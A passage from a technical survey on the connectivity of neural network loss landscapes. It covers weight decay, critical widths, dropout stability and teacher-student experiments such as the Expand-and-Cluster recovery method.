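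Two neurons with the same pattern and sign can merge by adding their vectors. This leaves the training outputs unchanged and can't raise the penalty, since the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Training then amounts to choosing one vector u for each pattern and sign. The outputs are linear in these vectors and the penalty is a sum of lengths, so the problem is convex.

If the loss is strictly convex in the outputs, as squared error is, all global minima give the same outputs on the training examples. The optimal vectors for each pattern and sign also share a single direction, because if two solutions used different directions, their average would fit at least as well with a smaller penalty.

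A solution is therefore a list of non-negative strengths, one for each available direction, that make the neurons' outputs on the training data add up to the optimal outputs. These lists form a polytope, a convex body with flat faces. Each non-zero strength needs its own neuron, so a network can have at most as many non-zero strengths as neurons. The whole polytope is connected, but the part that satisfies this limit may be split into separate pieces.

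### The staircase of connectivity

The critical widths depend on the vectors formed by each active neuron's outputs on the n examples. Kim and colleagues call a solution irreducible if these vectors are linearly independent. (Earlier, "irreducible" meant that no narrower network computes the same function.) They define m* as the smallest number of active neurons in an irreducible solution, and M* as the largest.

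For the penalised loss, the counterpart of r* is m*, the fewest neurons that can reach the lowest penalised loss achievable at any width. This number is at most n, because any set of more than n vectors with n entries is linearly dependent.

At width m*, there are finitely many global minima, so each is isolated. If two solutions used the same directions with different strengths, the output vectors would be linearly dependent and the network could do without one of its neurons, which contradicts the definition of m*. Each choice of directions therefore allows at most one solution, and there are finitely many choices.

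At width m* + 1, some solutions become connected, because a solution with m* active neurons now has an idle neuron into which any active one can move. But other solutions may still be isolated. At width M*, some irreducible solution is an isolated point, because it uses every neuron and has no linear dependence that would allow their strengths to change. The set of global minima is then disconnected unless this is the only solution, which can happen at width one.

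At width M* + 1 or more, every solution is connected to all its reorderings. If all the neurons are active, their output vectors must be linearly dependent, because there are more than M* of them. We can then raise some neurons' strengths and lower others, without changing the network's outputs, until one neuron's strength reaches zero.

The penalty also stays constant during this move. The dual of the convex problem assigns a coefficient to the output on each training example. At a global minimum, the penalty on each active neuron equals the sum of its outputs on the training examples, each multiplied by that example's coefficient. So if the total outputs don't change, neither does the total penalty. The freed neuron then provides the empty slot for exchanging the others.

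At width min(m* + M*, n + 1) or more, all global minima are connected. The first number comes from a straight line between an irreducible solution and one with only m* active neurons. Along this line, the network uses the neurons of both solutions, at most M* + m* in total. Every solution can reach a smallest one in this way, and the smallest ones can reach each other. The proof for n + 1 replaces the directions of one solution with those of another a few at a time, removing a neuron whenever the output vectors become dependent. Kim and colleagues needed this new argument because an existing proof for networks without weight decay freely changes the input weights of an idle neuron, which weight decay does not allow.

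At width n + 1 or more, there is also a path from any weight setting to any global minimum along which the penalised loss never rises. Every sublevel set is therefore connected, which is the broadest of the three claims about connection. For a network with k outputs, the width becomes kn + 1. MNIST has 60,000 training images and ten classes, so this width is 600,001 neurons in one hidden layer.

The width needed to connect all global minima can therefore be anywhere from m* + 1 to n + 1, depending on the data. Kim and colleagues give a procedure for computing m* and M* exactly, but it checks every set of up to n directions, so it is practical only for very small problems.

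### Two data points at widths one, two and three

Kim and colleagues illustrate the staircase with two training points, x = −√3 and x = √3, both with target 1. The penalty includes each neuron's bias, and β = 0.1. The loss before the penalty is half the sum of squared errors. The penalty lowers the optimal output at both points to 0.95.

Only three kinds of neuron can appear in a global minimum. Here they are at strength 1:

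| Neuron | Function | Output at −√3 | Output at √3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left | max(0, −0.866x + 0.5) | 2 | 0 |
| Right | max(0, 0.866x + 0.5) | 0 | 2 |

The penalty is β times the total strength. The two irreducible ways to produce 0.95 at both points are a single flat neuron of strength 0.95, or a left and a right neuron of strength 0.475 each. Both have a total strength of 0.95 and a penalised loss of 0.0975. Therefore m* = 1 and M* = 2, and their sum is 3, which equals n + 1.

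At width one, the only global minimum is the flat neuron with its bias and output weight both equal to √0.95 ≈ 0.975, so the network outputs 0.95 everywhere.

At width two, the global minima form three separate pieces. One is a curve of networks in which two flat neurons share the strength 0.95. The first neuron has all of it at one end of the curve, and the second has all of it at the other. The other two pieces are isolated points, one for each order of the left-right pair. The output of this pair is 0.475 between x ≈ −0.58 and x ≈ 0.58 and rises to 0.95 at the data points.

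**Width three.** All the global minima are connected. The left and right neurons can each have strength 0.95t and the flat neuron 0.95(1 − 2t), for any t between 0 and 1/2:

| t | Left, flat, right strengths | Output at 0 | Output at ±√3 | Output at 2√3 | Penalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.95, 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0975 |
| 1/4 | 0.2375, 0.475, 0.2375 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.31 | 0.0975 |
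| 1/2 | 0.475, 0, 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 1.66 | 0.0975 |

The network can exchange its left and right neurons by moving to t = 0, which leaves two neurons idle, and then growing the pair again in the opposite places. The loss stays constant throughout, but the predictions away from the data change considerably. When Kim and colleagues trained networks of width three and five on this problem, gradient descent reached various members of the family. Some runs stopped at a local minimum instead, but this happened less often at width five.

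Although the narrowest solution here is unique, adding one neuron doesn't connect all the global minima. The left-right pair computes a different function from the flat neuron, so it isn't a widened version of that neuron. The two have the same penalised loss only because the training set is finite.

### When the narrowest solution is not unique

The uniqueness assumption of Şimşek and colleagues can also fail in this setting. Without weight decay, rescaling the weights of one zero-loss ReLU network gives infinitely many others. Kim and colleagues therefore adapt the assumption by asking whether only one network is narrowest among those that fit the data exactly with the smallest weight-decay penalty.

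They keep the same two inputs and change the targets to 0.5 and 1.5. One network fits these targets with a flat neuron and a right neuron, each of strength 0.5. Another fits them with a left neuron of strength 0.25 and a right neuron of strength 0.75. Both networks have a total strength of 1, and no single neuron can fit the targets at that penalty. At x = 0, the first network outputs 0.75 and the second outputs 0.5, so they are not reorderings of each other. Here m* and M* are both 2, and the staircase result connects all global minima at width n + 1 = 3.

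These ties depend on the exact input values. With both targets equal to 1, moving the inputs from ±√3 to ±1.7 gives the flat neuron a strictly lower objective than the left-right pair, and moving them to ±1.8 gives the pair a strictly lower objective. In both cases the solution is unique up to reordering the neurons, and adding one neuron connects all the global minima.

Kim and colleagues conjecture that this is typical, and that datasets with more than one optimal function have zero volume among all datasets. If the solution is unique up to reordering for typical data, then m* = M* and the staircase has only one step, at m* + 1. Weight decay would then restore the uniqueness lost with finite data, and the conclusion of the one-neuron theorem would hold for most regularised two-layer ReLU networks.

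### One input without a bias

Eshima and Yamada studied networks simple enough that their global minima with and without weight decay can be compared. The networks have a scalar input and no biases, so a neuron with a positive input weight responds only to positive inputs, in proportion to their size, and one with a negative input weight responds only to negative inputs. Two slopes, one on each side of zero, determine the function.

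Without weight decay, a setting of the weights is a global minimum if the products of input and output weight add up to the best-fitting slope on each side of zero. These are two equations for 2m weights, so the set of global minima has dimension 2m − 2, however many examples there are. This differs from Cooper's p − n because two slopes usually can't fit all the examples exactly, so the lowest loss is above zero.

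With weight decay, the input and output weights of each neuron must have the same size, which leaves m free numbers. Their squares must sum to a fixed total on each side, so the dimension falls to m − 2. The table is for a penalty weak enough to leave both slopes non-zero.

| | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension at large width | 2m − 2 | m − 2 |
| Dimension at width 100, out of 200 | 198 | 98 |
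| Width two | Two connected pieces | Two isolated points |
| Width three or more | One connected set | One connected set |
| Extent | Unbounded | All points equally far from the origin |

At width three with weight decay, the set of global minima is a ring of six quarter-circle arcs. On each arc, two neurons together produce the output on one side of zero, and the third produces it on the other side. At the end of an arc, one of the two stops contributing and can then begin contributing on the opposite side, alongside the third neuron. Weight decay removes more than half of the set's dimensions but leaves it connected.

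This case also confirms that the width at the last step of the staircase is sufficient for connection but not always necessary. Here m* and M* are both 2, so with three or more examples the general theorem guarantees connection only from width four. However, the solution is unique up to reordering, and width three is enough.

If weight decay is too strong, the set of global minima shrinks to a single point. Eshima and Yamada consider networks whose output is divided by a factor α that may grow with the width. If the weight decay strength β shrinks more slowly than 1/α as the width grows, the only global minimum of a sufficiently wide network has all weights equal to zero. The theorem holds for any number of inputs.

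In their experiments, stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random part of the data, drove the weights to zero when β exceeded 1/α. AdamW, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay as a separate step, did not. The separate step can't be the whole explanation, because the related optimiser Adam also avoided the collapse when the penalty was part of the loss. The global minima of the penalised loss are therefore an unreliable guide to where these adaptive optimisers end up.

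## Connecting every low-loss solution through a wide layer or redundant neurons

The slide and transfer moves leave a network's function unchanged, so connecting two solutions that compute different functions requires a third move, which we can call a switch. A switch keeps every input weight fixed and moves the output weights in a straight line from one setting to another. The network's output is linear in its output weights, and squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification) are both convex in the output, so the loss along the line never exceeds the higher of the losses at its two ends.

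A switch joins two networks only if they have the same input weights, which separately trained networks do not. The input weights must therefore be matched first, which requires idle neurons, whose input weights can change without affecting the network's output. Some proofs get idle neurons from width alone, and others from redundancy in the solutions.

### Crowded neurons in ReLU networks

Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks with squared error and a weight penalty. As the width grows, some neurons' input weight vectors point in nearly the same direction. Merging a cluster of these neurons into one barely changes the function and leaves the rest of the cluster idle. The idle neurons' input weights can then change to match those of a good narrow network, and the output weights can shift to use only those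 neurons. If two wide networks can both reach the same narrow network this way, a path connects them.

Freeman and Bruna proved that the sublevel sets become connected in the limit of infinite width. At finite width the loss may rise along the path, and when the input has many dimensions, neurons crowd together slowly as the width grows. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* that the number of neurons that guarantees a small rise is exponential in the number of inputs.

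### One layer wider than the training set

Nguyen obtained exact connection at finite width by counting training examples instead. With n examples, a hidden neuron affects the training loss only through its n outputs on them. In a layer of n + 1 neurons, these output lists are linearly dependent, so at least one neuron's list is a weighted sum of the others. Moving that neuron's output weight to the others in the same proportions leaves it idle without changing any training output.

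Take a sigmoid network with input weights 1, 3, −2 and 2 and the three training inputs 0, 1 and 2. At those inputs,

σ(2x) = 0.479σ(x) + 0.562σ(3x) − 0.041σ(−2x),

up to rounding. The fourth neuron can therefore transfer its output weight to neurons that are not copies of it. The two sides agree only on the training data. At x = 0.5 the left side is 0.731 and the right side is 0.747, so the network's function changes between the data points.

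To join two networks A and B of width n + 1, the proof for one hidden layer runs as follows:

1. Adjust both networks, without changing their training outputs, until each has n neurons with linearly independent output lists.
2. Find a neuron in A whose list depends on the others and make it idle.
3. Use the idle neuron to free a neuron that does not yet match its counterpart in B, by copying it and taking over its output weight. Slide the freed neuron to the counterpart's input weights.
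4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until A has all of B's input weights, then switch to B's output weights.

Only the final switch changes the training outputs, and it never raises the loss above the higher of A's and B's losses. Every sublevel set is therefore connected, even when A and B compute different functions.

For deeper networks, Nguyen treats the outputs of the wide first layer as new training data for the layers above. Because these data are linearly independent, one can choose the network's final outputs and work backwards through the layers to find weights that produce them. This requires the later layers to become narrower towards the output. It also requires undoing each activation, so the activation must be strictly monotonic and take every real value. Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, meets this condition, but ReLU does not. For ReLU, Nguyen's theorem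 requires every hidden layer to have at least 2n neurons.

Nguyen's 2019 proof also needed 2n neurons in the first layer for leaky ReLU. Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, lowered this to n + 1. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the first layer would need 60,001 neurons, and with 784 inputs per neuron it would have 47 million weights. A ReLU network would need 120,000 neurons in every hidden layer, and each matrix between two such layers would hold 14.4 billion weights. Practical networks are far narrower. Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021), in *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, trained networks with 245 neurons per layer on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and both classified every training image correctly.

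Some datasets need the full n + 1 neurons. Suppose a network with two outputs must fit two examples with targets (1, 0) and (0, 1). At width two, the hidden outputs form a 2 × 2 matrix with one row per example and one column per neuron. The network can fit the targets only if this matrix has a non-zero determinant. Swapping the neurons swaps the columns and reverses the determinant's sign, so any path between the two orderings passes through a determinant of zero, where the fit fails. With a third neuron, a path between them can keep the fit throughout.

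Nguyen's general version of this argument requires as many linearly independent target vectors as hidden neurons, so the network must have at least as many outputs as hidden neurons. For a classifier with ten outputs, the argument covers only widths up to ten. The bound n + 1 is therefore the best possible over all datasets, but a typical classification dataset may need far fewer neurons.

### What connected sublevel sets mean for training

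Connected sublevel sets rule out every valley that ends at a poor loss. Such valleys include bad local minima and valleys with no lowest point, where the loss keeps decreasing towards a poor value as the weights grow.

Nguyen also proved that if any one hidden layer has n neurons and the later layers narrow towards the output, every valley reaches the lowest attainable loss. There may still be several valleys separated by ridges. The extra neuron in the first layer merges the valleys into one.

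Connected sublevel sets do not rule out plateaus. Suppose every neuron in a ReLU layer has such a negative bias that it outputs zero on all the training examples. Small changes to its weights leave its output at zero, and the network gives the same output for every example. Gradient descent can then adjust only the biases of later layers, so it never does better than a constant prediction, however wide the network is. A path to lower loss still exists. The inactive neurons' output weights can go to zero, their input weights can move to useful values, and changing the output weights again can then lower the loss. But the loss is flat along the first part of that path, so the gradient gives no direction to follow.

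A loss function with connected sublevel sets can also have saddle points. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that the absence of bad valleys makes a local search unlikely to get completely stuck, but does not make the search efficient.

### Networks that survive losing half their neurons

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. Kuditipudi and colleagues call a solution ε-dropout stable if, starting from any hidden layer, one can remove half the neurons in that layer and in every later hidden layer at once without raising the loss by more than ε. Removing neurons here means setting their outputs to zero and rescaling the remaining outputs by a common factor. Only one suitable half needs to exist in each layer, and the network need not have been trained with dropout.

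A path of straight segments connects any two ε-dropout-stable solutions, and the loss along it never exceeds the higher endpoint's loss by more than ε. The path below, for a sigmoid network with four neurons, connects two solutions of the three-point example that compute different functions, 2σ(x) − σ(3x) and 1.807σ(0.947x) − 0.807σ(4x). Each entry gives a neuron's input weight, then its output weight.

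| Step | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at solution A | 1, 1 | 3, −0.5 | 1, 1 | 3, −0.5 |
| Drop neurons 3 and 4, double 1 and 2 | 1, 2 | 3, −1 | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Slide neurons 3 and 4 | 1, 2 | 3, −1 | 0.947, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Switch from 1 and 2 to 3 and 4 | 1, 0 | 3, 0 | 0.947, 1.807 | 4, −0.807 |
| Slide neurons 1 and 2 | 0.947, 0 | 4, 0 | 0.947, 1.807 | 4, −0.807 |
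| Share the output with 1 and 2, reaching B | 0.947, 0.9035 | 4, −0.4035 | 0.947, 0.9035 | 4, −0.4035 |

The outputs at x = 0, 1 and 2 stay constant up to rounding. The output at x = 0.5 falls from 0.427 to 0.403 during the switch, the only step that changes the function. In this example, the surviving neurons of A and B occupy different positions. If the positions overlap, some of B's surviving neurons need a temporary position and must move back afterwards, which adds two segments.

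These solutions contain exact copies of neurons, so dropping half the neurons doesn't raise the loss. In a trained network, dropping half usually raises the loss by some ε. The loss rises on the steps that change output weights, and convexity keeps the increase within ε.

In a deeper network the loss is not convex in the lower layers' weights, so a straight line to the thinned network may cross high loss. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead empty the layers from the top down. With two hidden layers, this takes six segments:

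1. Drop half of the last hidden layer by moving only the final output weights.
2. In the idle half, build a second copy of the surviving half that uses only the surviving neurons of the layer below.
3. Switch the output to that copy.
4. Give the original half, now idle, the same reduced input weights.
5. Switch back, with no change in the function because the two halves are now identical.
6. Set the unused weights to zero, including those of the dropped neurons in the lower layer.

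The number of segments grows in proportion to the depth. Kuditipudi and colleagues also proved a version that frees fewer neurons but makes a stronger assumption, that small random disturbances inside the network barely affect its output. If a narrow network reaches low loss, a path can run through it once each layer of the wide networks has roughly as many idle neurons as the narrow network needs. They found such a path between two trained image classifiers, while the loss on the straight line between them reached 2.34.

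### A wide network with disconnected global minima

Kuditipudi and colleagues also proved that no fixed amount of extra width connects all global minima of every dataset. For any width h, they constructed a dataset that a teacher with only two ReLU neurons fits exactly, yet on which a student with h neurons has disconnected global minima. The inputs have h + 2 features, and the examples fall into four groups:

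| Group | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Features 3 to h + 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i, the example's number | i − 1 | One is 1, the rest −1 | 1 |
| 2 | i | i − 1 | One is 1, the rest 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 or 0, alternating | 0 or −1, alternating | All 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | One is −1, the rest 0 | 0 |

In groups 1, 2 and 4, the feature that differs from the rest rotates from one example to the next.

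The teacher computes ReLU(feature 1) − ReLU(feature 2), which is i − (i − 1) = 1 in the first two groups and 0 in the others. A different solution gives each of the h neurons one of the remaining features and an output weight of 1. Exactly one neuron is active on each example in the first two groups, and none is active in the others.

The first solution needs a negative output weight, while all h output weights in the second are positive. On any path from the second to the first, some output weight must reach zero before any becomes negative. At that moment, at most h − 1 neurons contribute, all with positive output weights, and no such network fits the data:

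- A neuron with a negative weight on any feature would respond to an example in group 3 or 4, where the target is 0. With only positive output weights, no other neuron could cancel that response.
- A positive weight on feature 1 or 2 would make the output grow with i, while the target stays at 1.
- So each neuron can use only features 3 to h + 2, with positive weights. There are h of these and at most h − 1 neurons, so some neuron must combine two. It responds more strongly in group 2 than in group 1, because the second feature is 0 there instead of −1, but the targets are the same.

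The loss must therefore rise along every path between the two solutions. Each solution still belongs to a continuous family, because ReLU neurons can be rescaled without changing the network's output. The minima therefore form disconnected sets rather than isolated points.

This does not contradict Nguyen's theorems, because the dataset grows with the network. It has more than 3h examples, so the student is always narrower than those theorems require. The construction proves that comparing the network's width with the teacher's is not enough to guarantee connection, and that a guarantee must also involve the data or the particular solutions. The all-positive solution is not dropout stable, since removing any neuron changes the output on some examples from 1 to 0. The construction is highly artificial, and it does not settle whether training would ever find that solution.

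### Redundancy from stochastic gradient descent

Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019) proved in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) produces dropout-stable networks when they are wide enough. Their two-layer network outputs the average of its neurons' contributions, and training uses each example once, with small steps. When the network is very wide, each neuron's weights behave almost like an independent random draw from one distribution that evolves during training, so averaging the contributions of half the neurons gives nearly the same output as averaging them all.

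Dropping all but M neurons changes the loss by at most a constant times √(log M / M), plus a term that vanishes as the step size shrinks. This bound does not depend on the original width or the number of inputs. Seven straight segments can therefore join two SGD solutions with a rise in loss of order √(log m / m), where m is the width, even if the two runs used different training samples, starting distributions and numbers of steps. Without the constant, √(log m / m) is 0.091 at width 800 and 0.050 at width 3,200.

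The constant grows exponentially with the cube of the training time (the number of steps times the step size), which is a serious limitation. The theorem also assumes a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU. For networks with at least four layers, Shevchenko and Mondelli keep the weights of the first and last layers at their random starting values, and the width must be large compared with the input dimension.

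Their experiments used ReLU and trained every layer. At width 3,200, removing half the neurons raised the classification error on MNIST from under 2% to about 3%. On CIFAR-10, with inputs processed by a pretrained image network, the error rose from under 14% to under 16%. Stability weakens with depth. Even at width 12,800, removing half the neurons lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.6 percentage points in a four-layer network, compared with 1 point in a three-layer network.

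### Retraining the surviving half

Dropout stability only allows the remaining neurons to be rescaled, while Nguyen and colleagues allow new weights in the layers above them. For each layer, they keep at least half the neurons and train a small network on their outputs. If all these small networks reach low loss, a path of equally low loss connects the two solutions. The small networks are built from idle neurons in the layers above, so the higher layers can be narrower when the lower layers have better features.

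This permits much narrower networks than Nguyen's n + 1. Two adjacent layers of about √n neurons have about n weights between them, enough to memorise n examples. Nguyen and colleagues therefore prove connection for ReLU networks whose last two hidden layers have of the order of √n neurons, provided the solutions meet these conditions:

- Different training examples produce different outputs in each of the earlier hidden layers.
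- The outputs of half the neurons in the second-to-last hidden layer have no special alignments, such as too many examples lying on one plane.
- Removing part of the last hidden layer and refitting the output weights barely raises the loss.

For MNIST, √n is about 245, but with the theorem's constants, ten outputs and equal widths, its condition requires about 3,100 neurons in each of the two layers. That is about a twentieth of 60,001, though still more than the networks in the paper's experiments had. In those experiments, retrained subnetworks reached nearly zero loss at about 200 neurons per layer on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. Dropout stability needed about 2,000 on MNIST and still failed at 3,000 on CIFAR-10.

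In another of their results, a classifier needs only twice as many neurons per hidden layer as there are classes, or 20 for MNIST's ten digits. This requires that hyperplanes can separate the classes perfectly in every layer, even after removing as many neurons as there are classes. Hyperplanes must also separate the classes in the raw inputs, which is a strong restriction on the data because it means a network without any hidden layer could already classify all the training examples.

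These theorems connect only pairs of solutions that meet the conditions, and other valleys may exist. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether layers of width order √n are enough to connect every sublevel set in networks with more than two hidden layers.

### How fast the barrier shrinks with width

Low-loss solutions can be connected without meeting extra conditions if a small rise in loss is acceptable. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) revisits Freeman and Bruna's merging argument and calculates how quickly this rise disappears as the network widens. The network has one hidden ReLU layer of width m, d inputs, one output and no biases. Each neuron's input weight vector has length at most 1, and the loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute output weights. The rest of the loss must be convex in the output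 and have a bounded slope, which allows two-class cross-entropy but rules out squared error.

For any fixed loss level above the lowest that networks of any width can approach, a path joins any two networks of width m at or below that level. With d ≥ 2 inputs, the loss along the path exceeds the level by at most a constant times m^(−1/(d−1)). For networks close to the lowest loss, the bound shrinks more slowly, as m^(−1/(d+1)). With a single input, the loss need not rise above the level once the width is at least four. These results apply to the expected loss over the data distribution, so the required width does not depend on the number of training examples.

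The exponent comes from how neurons crowd together. Rescaling each active neuron so that its input weight vector has length 1 lowers the penalty and places all these vectors on a sphere. Covering a sphere in d dimensions with patches of diameter δ takes about (1/δ)^(d−1) patches, so when d is large, the vectors crowd together very slowly as the network widens. Halving the bound requires twice the width for two inputs, 1,024 times the width for 11 inputs, and about 5 × 10²³⁵ times the width for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The theorem is therefore informative only for networks with very few inputs, though real networks may use a much smaller set of directions than the worst case allows.

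Baturin tested paths between trained networks with one, two and four inputs and widths from 8 to 128. One run used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For the 720 pairs of width 16 or more in that run, the loss on the best path found exceeded the chosen level by at most 0.000017, while the loss on straight lines exceeded it by a median of 0.048. With cross-entropy, the largest excess was 0.10, about 80% of the chosen level. A large excess may mean only that the search missed a better path. Baturin does not treat either run as evidence for the predicted rate.

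### Width, activation and what each theorem connects

In this table, n is the number of training examples, m the width and d the number of inputs. The first row gives the one-neuron theorem for comparison.

| Source | Width required | Activation | What is connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Şimşek and colleagues | One more than the minimal width in each hidden layer | Smooth and never zero | All reorderings of a unique narrowest solution |
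| Kuditipudi and colleagues | No minimum | ReLU | Any two ε-dropout-stable solutions, with a rise of at most ε |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Twice the number of classes in each hidden layer | Strictly monotonic on some interval | Pairs of solutions whose layers separate the classes linearly, for linearly separable data |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Order √n in the last two hidden layers | ReLU | Pairs of solutions with sufficiently varied and redundant features |
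| Nguyen | n + 1 in the first hidden layer, later layers narrowing | Leaky ReLU and similar | Every sublevel set |
| Kim and colleagues | n + 1 in the only hidden layer, one output | ReLU | Every sublevel set of the loss with weight decay |
| Nguyen | 2n in every hidden layer | ReLU | Every sublevel set |
| Shevchenko and Mondelli | Rise shrinks as √(log m / m) with one hidden layer | Smooth | Solutions from one-pass SGD |
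| Baturin | Rise shrinks as m^(−1/(d−1)) with one hidden layer | ReLU | All networks below a fixed penalised loss |
| Freeman and Bruna | Infinite-width limit with one hidden layer | ReLU | Every sublevel set of the penalised squared error |

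## Where small trained networks end up

The theorems so far describe which solutions exist and which paths join them, but not whether gradient descent reaches such a solution. One can check whether a small student network has reached its teacher's expansion manifold by inspecting its weights, because each hidden neuron of a network on that manifold is either a copy of a teacher neuron or zero-type.

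Suppose the teacher is 2σ(x) − σ(3x), and a student with five neurons ends training with (input, output) weights (1, 0.7), (3, −1), (1, 1.3), (0.6, 5) and (0.6, −5). The first and third neurons are copies of one teacher neuron, the second is a copy of the other, and the last two cancel. Merging the first and third into one neuron with output weight 2 and deleting the last two gives back the teacher. The same sorting can therefore be used to prune the network without changing its function.

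### Sorting 500 neurons

Şimşek and colleagues ran this check on 50 students of width ten. The teacher had two inputs, four hidden neurons and one output, and the training data were 1,681 points on a regular grid. All neurons used the activation softplus(x) + α·sigmoid(γx), which meets the conditions of Theorem 4.2, so no other kind of neuron can occur at zero loss.

Each student started from random weights. The Adam optimiser trained it on the full dataset until the loss fell below 10⁻⁷, and a second, more precise optimiser then continued the training. All 50 students reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶, and all 500 hidden neurons fell into the two classes. Of these, 34 had an output weight of zero and 54 belonged to pairs whose two neurons cancelled each other. The rest were copies of teacher neurons or belonged to larger cancelling groups. Pruning reduces every student to the teacher's four neurons.

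The counting formula gives 20,479,560 pieces for the expansion manifold of a four-neuron solution at width ten. If the 50 runs had landed on these pieces with equal probability, about 59 neurons would have had output weight zero and about 63 would have been in cancelling pairs. Training seems to leave neurons idle less often than that, but 50 runs on one teacher are weak evidence.

The clean sorting nearly follows from Theorem 4.2. The theorem assumes data that cover every input, whereas the grid is finite, but a student has only 30 weights to fit 1,681 targets, which leaves little room for the extra solutions that small datasets allow. Beyond the theorem, the experiment shows that training reached zero loss in every run at this width, which it often fails to do when the student is only one neuron wider than the teacher. The experiment cannot show whether gradient descent is more likely to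 find copies than other exact solutions, because there are no others here.

Sareen and colleagues used the same activation for the same reason, and trained with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients. They trained a student of width ten on a teacher of width two. Eight of the student's neurons formed two groups, and the neurons in each group had the same input weight as one of the teacher's neurons. The output weights in each group added up to that teacher neuron's output weight, which was 10 for one and 8 for the other. The remaining two student neurons cancelled each other out.

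In a student of width three, one neuron copied a teacher neuron with input weight −1. The other two both had an input weight of about 3 and split the teacher's output weight of 10 into 6.62 and 3.38. Any other split would compute the same function and so have the same loss. The student stopped partway along one of the lines that make up the expansion manifold. Sareen and colleagues describe their theory as a result about which minima exist, and they don't prove which ones gradient descent reaches.

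### Recovering a hidden network

If every zero-loss student contains all of its teacher's neurons, then someone who can see only a network's outputs could train wide students to imitate it and recover its weights from theirs. Martinelli and colleagues built their Expand-and-Cluster method on this idea.

Students as wide as the teacher would have no extra neurons to prune, but they rarely reach zero loss. For one teacher with four neurons and four inputs, all 20 students of width four stopped at a positive loss. For another teacher, with 16 inputs, 2 of 1,024 students of width four succeeded. When Martinelli and colleagues used the same amount of computation on 128 students of width 32, 72 succeeded.

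The method therefore trains wide students and shrinks them afterwards:

1. Train students of increasing width until one reaches nearly zero loss.
2. Train several students of that width, usually between 10 and 50, from different random starts.
3. Pool their first-layer neurons and group those with similar input weights. Copies of a teacher neuron recur in most students, while the redundant neurons differ from one student to the next, so only large and well-aligned groups are kept.
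4. Replace each group by a single neuron. In a deeper network, train new students on the outputs of the recovered layer and repeat.
5. Adjust all the recovered weights with further training.

Clustering across students is necessary because larger networks don't reach exactly zero loss in a reasonable time. Their copies of the teacher's neurons are therefore only approximate, and one student may not be enough to show which neurons matter.

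Martinelli and colleagues first tried the method on 150 artificial teachers with 2 to 32 inputs and two, four or eight hidden neurons. To make the teachers hard to imitate, they modelled them on XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Teachers with random weights are easier because their input weight vectors tend to be nearly perpendicular. With students four times as wide as the teacher, the method recovered 118 of the 150 teachers, or 79%. It found the exact width for 111 of these, and the other seven reconstructions had up to four extra neurons, which were zero-type or constant. Recovery became harder as the number of teacher neurons per input grew. For a teacher with eight neurons and two inputs, the students' loss was still falling slowly after more than a day of training.

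They then recovered networks that had learned to classify images, each with one hidden layer of 64 to 256 neurons. The students learned from these networks' numerical outputs, so knowing only the predicted class would not be enough.

| Dataset | Activations tested | Recovered width ÷ true width | Within 10% of the true width |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 7 | 1.01 to 1.12 | 6 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 4 | 1.04 to 1.28 | 1 |
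| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 4 | 1.00 to 1.92 | 3 |

The input weights of the recovered neurons pointed in almost the same directions as the originals. But the "less than 10% overhead" in the paper's abstract holds for only 10 of these 15 networks. For the ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, the method returned nearly twice as many neurons as the original had. For a network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, trained on MNIST, it returned four extra neurons in the last hidden layer.

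Ordinary pruning did worse at this task. Martinelli and colleagues applied three existing methods to wide students of a teacher network with 128 tanh neurons, and none of them matched the teacher's outputs closely at the teacher's width. Two of the three remove individual weights, which seldom eliminates a whole neuron. Pruning usually accepts a small loss of accuracy to get a smaller network, whereas recovering a teacher requires the smaller network to compute the same function.

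With standard activations, the students contain other neurons besides copies and zero-type neurons. In one softplus student, four neurons together reproduced a single teacher neuron, with two of them supplying a linear correction. Other neurons had their threshold outside the range of the data, so their output on the data was almost constant or almost linear. Pruning such a network means replacing those neurons with an equivalent linear function as well as merging duplicates.

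### Small datasets and unknown targets

These experiments used small networks, a known teacher and training to almost exactly zero loss. Each of these makes the grouping more likely, and most practical training has none of them.

In these tests, the teacher and the plentiful data leave a single narrow solution, up to the known symmetries. XOR is a simple task with more than one narrow solution. Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR from random starts and obtained six distinct solutions. These form two families that compute different functions and agree only on inputs for which the task specifies an output. A wider network that solves XOR could lie on the expansion manifold of a solution from either family, or on none of these manifolds.

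When the data leave many weights undetermined, a network can also fit them without forming duplicate neurons. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026), a ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons quickly fits four training points while the directions of its neurons remain widely scattered. The neurons gather into two groups, each with a common direction, only much later, under weight decay. This late grouping is consistent with Kim and colleagues' result that, at a global minimum with weight decay, all neurons with the same activation pattern and sign share one direction.

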